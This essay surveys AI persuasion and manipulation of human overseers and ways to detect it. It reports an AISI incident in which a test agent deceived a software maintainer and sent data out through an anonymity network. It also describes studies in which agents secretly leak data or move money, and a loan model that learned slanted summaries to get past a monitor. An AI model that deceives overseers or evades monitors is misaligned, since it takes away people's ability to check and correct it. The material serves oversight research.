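The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's staff discovered it on 28 July, after general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They found the malicious code within minutes and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The later review covered more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record. AISI had a complete record of the deception throughout, but nobody had been reading it. The alert came from network traffic, which the agent's arguments couldn't influence.

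The maintainer had some advantages over the retail analyst. A maintainer who can read the code can judge it without trusting whoever sent it. A project also loses little by turning down a stranger's contribution, whereas rejecting the agent's work is harder for the analyst, who has a meeting at three and has found the agent useful for months.

A single refusal is weak evidence about how persuasive the agent was, since even an approach that works nine times out of ten sometimes fails. The incident also can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

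### The missing large-scale effects

The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI persuasion hasn't shown up in election results, even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. He points to the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the adverts had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

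A few campaigns also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. In one campaign, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which amounts to 17 to 34 long conversations per 10,000 voters contacted. Tadepalli adds that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience, and that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. He calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have already agreed to listen.

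Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An AI can write an argument for almost nothing, so a saving of only 25–52% suggests that reaching people accounts for much of the cost. Linch gives AI persuasion outside the laboratory a lower rating partly because of the same lack of visible effects.

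These arguments fit the eight-week experiment well. Chatbots can't do much to an election if people rarely talk to them about voting. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

One reply is that few people have seriously tried. AI-generated adverts have little in common with the long conversations that work in experiments. The text-message campaign did use conversations, but its results mostly measure how many voters answered. If more people start asking AI for political advice, the effect of each conversation will matter more. Low uptake is therefore a good reason to expect small effects now, but it is weaker evidence that they will stay small.

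Another reply is that elections are a poor way to measure persuasion. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in the Democrats' favour could hide a one-point gain for Republicans from their adverts. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of people and random assignment to detect their covert effect. If a company did the same to ten million users and changed support for a policy by one point, it would have changed the views of 100,000 people, and an ordinary opinion poll wouldn't show why. Linch also thinks that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking, and that experiments may not bring out the models' full ability.

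The third reply is that successful manipulation leaves few traces. The public knows about the Reddit test because the researchers disclosed it, and about the attempt on the maintainer because of an alert about network traffic. OpenAI's reports cover only the influence operations it caught, which may have been less skilled than the ones it missed. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists other known uses, such as state-linked actors using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, but says such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

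Someone could use this reply to explain away any lack of evidence, so it needs a limit. The more likely we would be to hear about manipulation, the more the lack of reports counts against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of manipulation is common. If there was an 80% chance that it would have come to light by now if it were common, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 17%. If there was only a 5% chance, their estimate should fall to about 49%.

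A campaign that swings millions of votes is probably nearer the first case, because rival parties, pollsters and journalists are looking for one. Tadepalli's argument, which he limits to political and social media persuasion, is fairly strong there. A misleading report that an overseer approves at work is probably nearer the second. If the retail analyst signs off a useless discount scheme, the chain can blame its disappointing year on the weather or a competitor, and it has little reason to go back and count the models.

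## Tests of methods for detecting manipulation

A company could check whether its AI agents are misleading their overseers by having someone read the transcripts, the full records of what the agents wrote and did. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how well people and an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, can do this. They showed both the same transcripts and asked whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The people were paid fact-checkers from an online panel who had no special expertise but could look things up. For each transcript, the researchers took one majority answer from about three people and another from 20 runs of the model.

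### People, models and teams

The transcripts came from three sources. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get its student to do something risky, such as click a suspicious link or run unreadable code. In Web of Lies, an assistant defends wrong answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an office job while secretly doing something harmful, such as leaking information. About two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so a reader who called every transcript suspicious would have scored well above 50%.

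| Task | People | GPT-5-mini | Calling everything suspicious (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | 64% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% | 67% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | 67% |

Each score comes from only 60 or 64 transcripts, so chance could easily shift it by 5 or 6 points. The people's lead on Hidden Agenda is only one transcript. They still did well there, perhaps because they could see what the tutor was asking for and didn't have to judge its honesty from its manner, which people do badly. On SHADE-Arena, both the people and the model scored lower than someone would by answering "suspicious" every time.

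Some of the judgments marked wrong in SHADE-Arena may have been right. Xu and colleagues counted a run as honest if the agent finished its office job but didn't complete the harmful task. Those runs could include agents that tried the harmful task and failed, and a reader who noticed the attempt would have been marked wrong. Hidden Agenda may have been too easy. Its honest transcripts began like the deceptive ones, but another model wrote the rest, so readers could have told them apart by style.

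People and the model tended to detect different things. In Hidden Agenda, people caught a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model flagged malicious links presented as study material. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the model flagged wrong amounts in routine transactions.

This suggests combining them. They disagreed on 60% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right about 80% of the time. That is less promising than it sounds, because two people answering by coin flip would disagree half the time, and someone who always knew which of them was right would score 75%.

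In practice, nobody knows whether to believe the model or people working without help. On the deception tasks, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. When the researchers used confidence to choose between their answers, the combination did no better than the model alone on any of the three tasks.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the model split each question into smaller ones, answer those it was sure of and pass the rest to people. This helped with some research and reading questions, but the method got all 17 deception transcripts in that test wrong. In one of them, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved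 money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

The same thing could happen to a careful human overseer. The experts in Ma and colleagues' hiring task often checked the work by splitting it into parts, which is a good way to find a wrong number. But the retail analyst could check every part of her agent's report and never ask why the agent compared those particular branches.

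### When people overrule a good detector

A detector is only useful if people act on its warnings. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested whether people do, using 373 participants and a made-up AI lie detector. Participants read short accounts, half of them deceptive, of events such as an operation or a car accident. They saw the detector's verdict on each account and then gave their own on the same sliding scale. Some were told that the detector was right 89% of the time, and others 54%.

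The researchers scored the verdicts by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The better detector scored 0.90, but the people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. The people who saw the poor detector's verdicts scored 0.57 and the detector itself scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

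On a 100-point scale, people moved verdicts of "deceptive" an average of about 19 points towards "truthful", but moved verdicts of "truthful" only about 5 points towards "deceptive". They also moved further from confident verdicts of "deceptive" than from hesitant ones. The scale may partly explain this, because a confident verdict is near one end and anyone who prefers the middle has further to move. But that doesn't explain why people resisted verdicts of "deceptive" so much more than verdicts of "truthful". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and dislike calling someone a liar.

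A more charitable explanation is that participants may have assumed lies were less common than they were, since the instructions didn't say that half the accounts were lies. Someone who assumed that one in ten was a lie should have concluded that an accusation from the 89% detector had only about a 47% chance of being right. One in ten was too low for the experiment, but it may well be too high for reports at work. If one report in a hundred is manipulative, and a detector judges 89% of both honest and manipulative reports correctly, only about 8% of its warnings will be right.

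An overseer has good reason to dismiss most of those warnings, but if she does, she will also dismiss the real ones. The detector would help her more if each warning led to a quick check, such as counting the models in the agent's code. The study also dealt with lies told by people, and its detector's verdicts were made up from the known answers. Loconte and colleagues note that real lie-detection models vary widely in accuracy and often do poorly on new kinds of material.

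### Manipulative cues and their effects

A reviewer can also check a transcript for known manipulation tactics. This requires a list of tactics but little knowledge of the subject under discussion. A manipulative cue is a sign of such a tactic in the text. Its effect is how much it changes what the other person believes or does, and cues and effects don't always occur together.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards arguing for one side, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the other.

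In the policy conversations, another AI model checked every response for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the other version. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of four measures of whether people changed their views or acted on them. Both were more effective than the cards on three of those measures.

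In other cases, the instruction to manipulate did have an effect, leading more people to strengthen an existing view about the investment and more to reverse their view of the supplement. So cues matter somewhat, but having more than three times as many often made no measurable difference. This fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that psychological tactics didn't lead more people to choose harmful options.

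People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. The researchers didn't assign these cues at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. They also tested many combinations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the findings are probably due to chance.

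The cue counts depend on the accuracy of the AI judge that made them. The judge agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. A subtle manipulator would presumably produce more responses like those in the harder set. Every AI in the study also had a hidden goal, so the results don't measure how often the judge would flag an honest adviser.

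Counting cues is still a reasonable way to measure attempts at manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues consider harmful in themselves, but it doesn't reliably show whether an overseer has been misled. For example, the retail agent's report on one model out of forty would get a perfect score because it doesn't appeal to guilt or fear or create false urgency.

### What benchmarks can predict

Benchmarks test many models in the same situations and compare how manipulative they are. An overseer might hope to avoid reading transcripts by choosing a model that scores well, but this depends on whether the score predicts what the model will do in her own work.

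*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as advising someone on a purchase or a career. Each model had a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses. An AI judge then scored the conversation for 15 strategies, from fabrication to emotional blackmail. Four of the five models with the highest Chatbot Arena ratings also had the four highest manipulation scores. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the second-highest rating but a much lower manipulation score.

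This is some evidence that more capable models manipulate more when given a reason to, and that developers can prevent it. But it compares very few models, and the highly rated ones also differ in who made them and how. Chatbot Arena ratings may also partly reflect skill at pleasing people. The test gave every model a hidden objective, so it measures what a model does with one, not whether it would form one by itself.

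The scoring also has problems. Under its instructions, the judge could count even one extra sentence of empathy as manipulation and had to be reluctant to give a score of zero. Its scores had a correlation of 0.459 with human raters' scores, so each set accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Yue and colleagues found a much closer link between cues and effects than Akbulut and colleagues did. Users were less able to hold on to their own judgement in conversations with higher manipulation scores, with a correlation of −0.89. But GPT-4o simulated the users, under instructions that gave them a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the AI hit a weak point. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the user's resistance. The link was therefore partly built into the test, and the experiments with real people are better evidence.

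Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested more directly whether a model's score in one situation predicts its behaviour in another. They tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In a bargaining game, for example, models could gain by overstating how much they valued something. In a sales task, models answered a buyer's questions about a product that might have known defects. In a third setting, models sorted a manager's email under a hidden instruction that discouraged passing on messages about certain topics.

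The researchers ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each setting and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the models ranked in the same order in two settings, and −1 means they ranked in opposite orders. Across the ten pairs formed by the first five settings, the average correlation was 0.055, and four were negative. For example, the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales.

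With only six models, chance alone would typically move that average by about 0.14 if the rankings were unrelated. The result therefore counts against a strong general tendency to manipulate but can't rule out a weak one. The settings also measured different things. The debate score measured an effect, how far the model shifted a jury's beliefs, while the sales score counted misleading and false answers. One game scored models on how little they contributed to a shared fund, which they could do without misleading anyone. These differences probably explain some of the disagreement between rankings.

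Zaman and colleagues found a more regular pattern in what led models to manipulate. When a model had to distort facts, the main influence was how hard it was to succeed honestly, for instance because the product was defective. When it had to misrepresent what it would do, instructions and incentives mattered more. They developed this distinction on five settings and correctly predicted that the email task would follow the second pattern.

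This is a reason for the retail chain to test agents on discount schemes that didn't work. An agent can get a successful scheme approved by reporting it honestly, so a test using only successful schemes would show very little about what the agent does when an honest report would prevent approval.

### Visible reasoning and internal states

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer who can read it may find an explicit plan to mislead her. Xu and colleagues removed this reasoning from their transcripts because it would have made deception too easy for both people and AI to detect. However, the UK AI Security Institute has reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor the most advanced models.

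Researchers are also trying to detect deception from a model's internal state. They commonly train a small program to recognise patterns of activity inside the model that accompany deceptive answers. If this worked, an overseer could detect deception without knowing the subject, as with eliciting latent knowledge.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't yet show that such a detector works, because they lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a case as strategic, researchers have to judge what the model believes and wants, and they often can't do that from its words alone.

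One difficulty is telling a deliberate strategy from a learned habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run out to play. It may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues describe a similar case with a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this or picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

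Role-play causes another problem. Models are usually reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in a fictional situation that encourages deception. The model may then be playing a dishonest character without trying to make anyone believe anything. A prompt can also lead a model to take a false claim to be true. If the model then repeats the claim, it contradicts what it says in other conversations but is being honest in that one.

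Suppose researchers label 100 answers as deceptive, but 80 are role-play and only 20 are real attempts to fool someone. A detector that recognises only role-play would catch 80% of the labelled answers but none of the real attempts. The researchers would probably reject a detector that recognises only real deception, because it would catch just 20% of the labelled answers.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this:

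- looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions
- using its visible reasoning to label the examples
- training models to be deceptive on purpose
- collecting cases from real use
- hoping that detectors built on simple cases also work on complex ones

They think these are worth trying but probably not enough. Real cases can be as ambiguous as staged ones, as AISI found with the agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer.

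The problem is less severe for manipulation as defined here, which doesn't require a conscious plan. If training taught the loan model to write slanted summaries because they got past the monitor, the summaries are manipulative even if the model planned nothing. Researchers could label the summaries by comparing them with the applications. But a detector trained on such cases might recognise only habits and miss a model that is planning, which the overseer would also want to know about because it could adapt to her checks.

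### Random assignment as an audit

The coin-flip check described earlier, which secretly assigns an adviser's lean at random, avoids the labelling problem because nobody has to mark anything as deceptive. If the overseers choose between options A and B, the adviser's influence is

influence = (share choosing A when the adviser leans to A) − (share choosing A when it leans to B).

Zero means the lean made no difference on average, and 100 points means overseers always followed it. In the trial with professional analysts, the agent's influence on the choices of method was 72 points. Akbulut and colleagues also randomly assigned the direction of persuasion, so the design works outside data analysis.

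The main cost is the number of decisions. Suppose an organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting an influence of a given size, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no influence. If overseers choose A with probability *p*₁ under one lean and *p*₂ under the other, the number of decisions it needs under each lean is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

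The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For an influence of 10 points, with *p*₁ at 0.55 and *p*₂ at 0.45, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 decisions under each lean and 780 in all. A team of ten overseers who each make four such decisions a week would need about 20 weeks.

| Influence | Decisions needed under each lean |
|---|---|
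| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 95 |
| 30 points | about 40 |

Detecting an influence half as large takes roughly four times as many decisions. An audit of this kind can quickly reveal overseers who follow nearly all of the AI's advice, but a small office will struggle to detect a slight influence. Even with 390 decisions under each lean, a measured influence of zero would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

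Flipping the coin for each case is better than flipping it once for each overseer. An overseer who generally prefers A will then do so under both leans, so her preference will mostly cancel out. If each overseer gets the same lean for 20 cases in a row, her decisions aren't independent evidence. Even a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same person would nearly double the number of decisions needed.

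An average influence of 10 points could mean that every overseer is slightly easier to sway, or that one in ten follows the adviser completely while the others ignore it. The organisation would want to change the review process in the first case and help one person in the second, but telling the cases apart takes many decisions from each overseer.

The audit measures influence, not harm. If both options are equally good, following the adviser does no harm, however large its influence. To estimate harm, the organisation needs to know the right answer in at least some cases, such as old ones where the better option has since become clear. In those cases, an influence of 10 points would mean that overseers make 10 more mistakes per hundred decisions when the adviser leans towards the wrong answer than when it leans towards the right one.

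The auditor also has to be able to control which way the adviser leans, and some models don't lean as instructed. In Zaman and colleagues' email task, Anthropic's Claude almost never suppressed messages, even when its instructions permitted manipulation. If an adviser doesn't argue for its assigned side, the measured influence will be near zero even if the overseers would have followed anything it told them. Someone therefore has to check that the adviser did argue for that side.

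If the auditor can't control which way the adviser leans, they can withhold its advice at random instead. The adviser records a recommendation in every case, and a coin flip decides whether the overseer sees it. If her decision matches the recommendation 80% of the time when she sees it and 55% when she doesn't, seeing the advice raised her rate of agreement by 25 percentage points. This measures the influence of the adviser she actually uses, but it can't separate good advice from bad, because an excellent adviser could produce the same increase by correcting her mistakes.

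Withholding advice is also harder when the adviser did the analysis. The chain could hide its agent's recommendation from the retail analyst, but she would still be looking at branches the agent picked and a model it chose out of forty. To remove all of the agent's influence, the chain would have to have her analyze the raw sales records herself, which it could do for a few schemes a year but not for 390.
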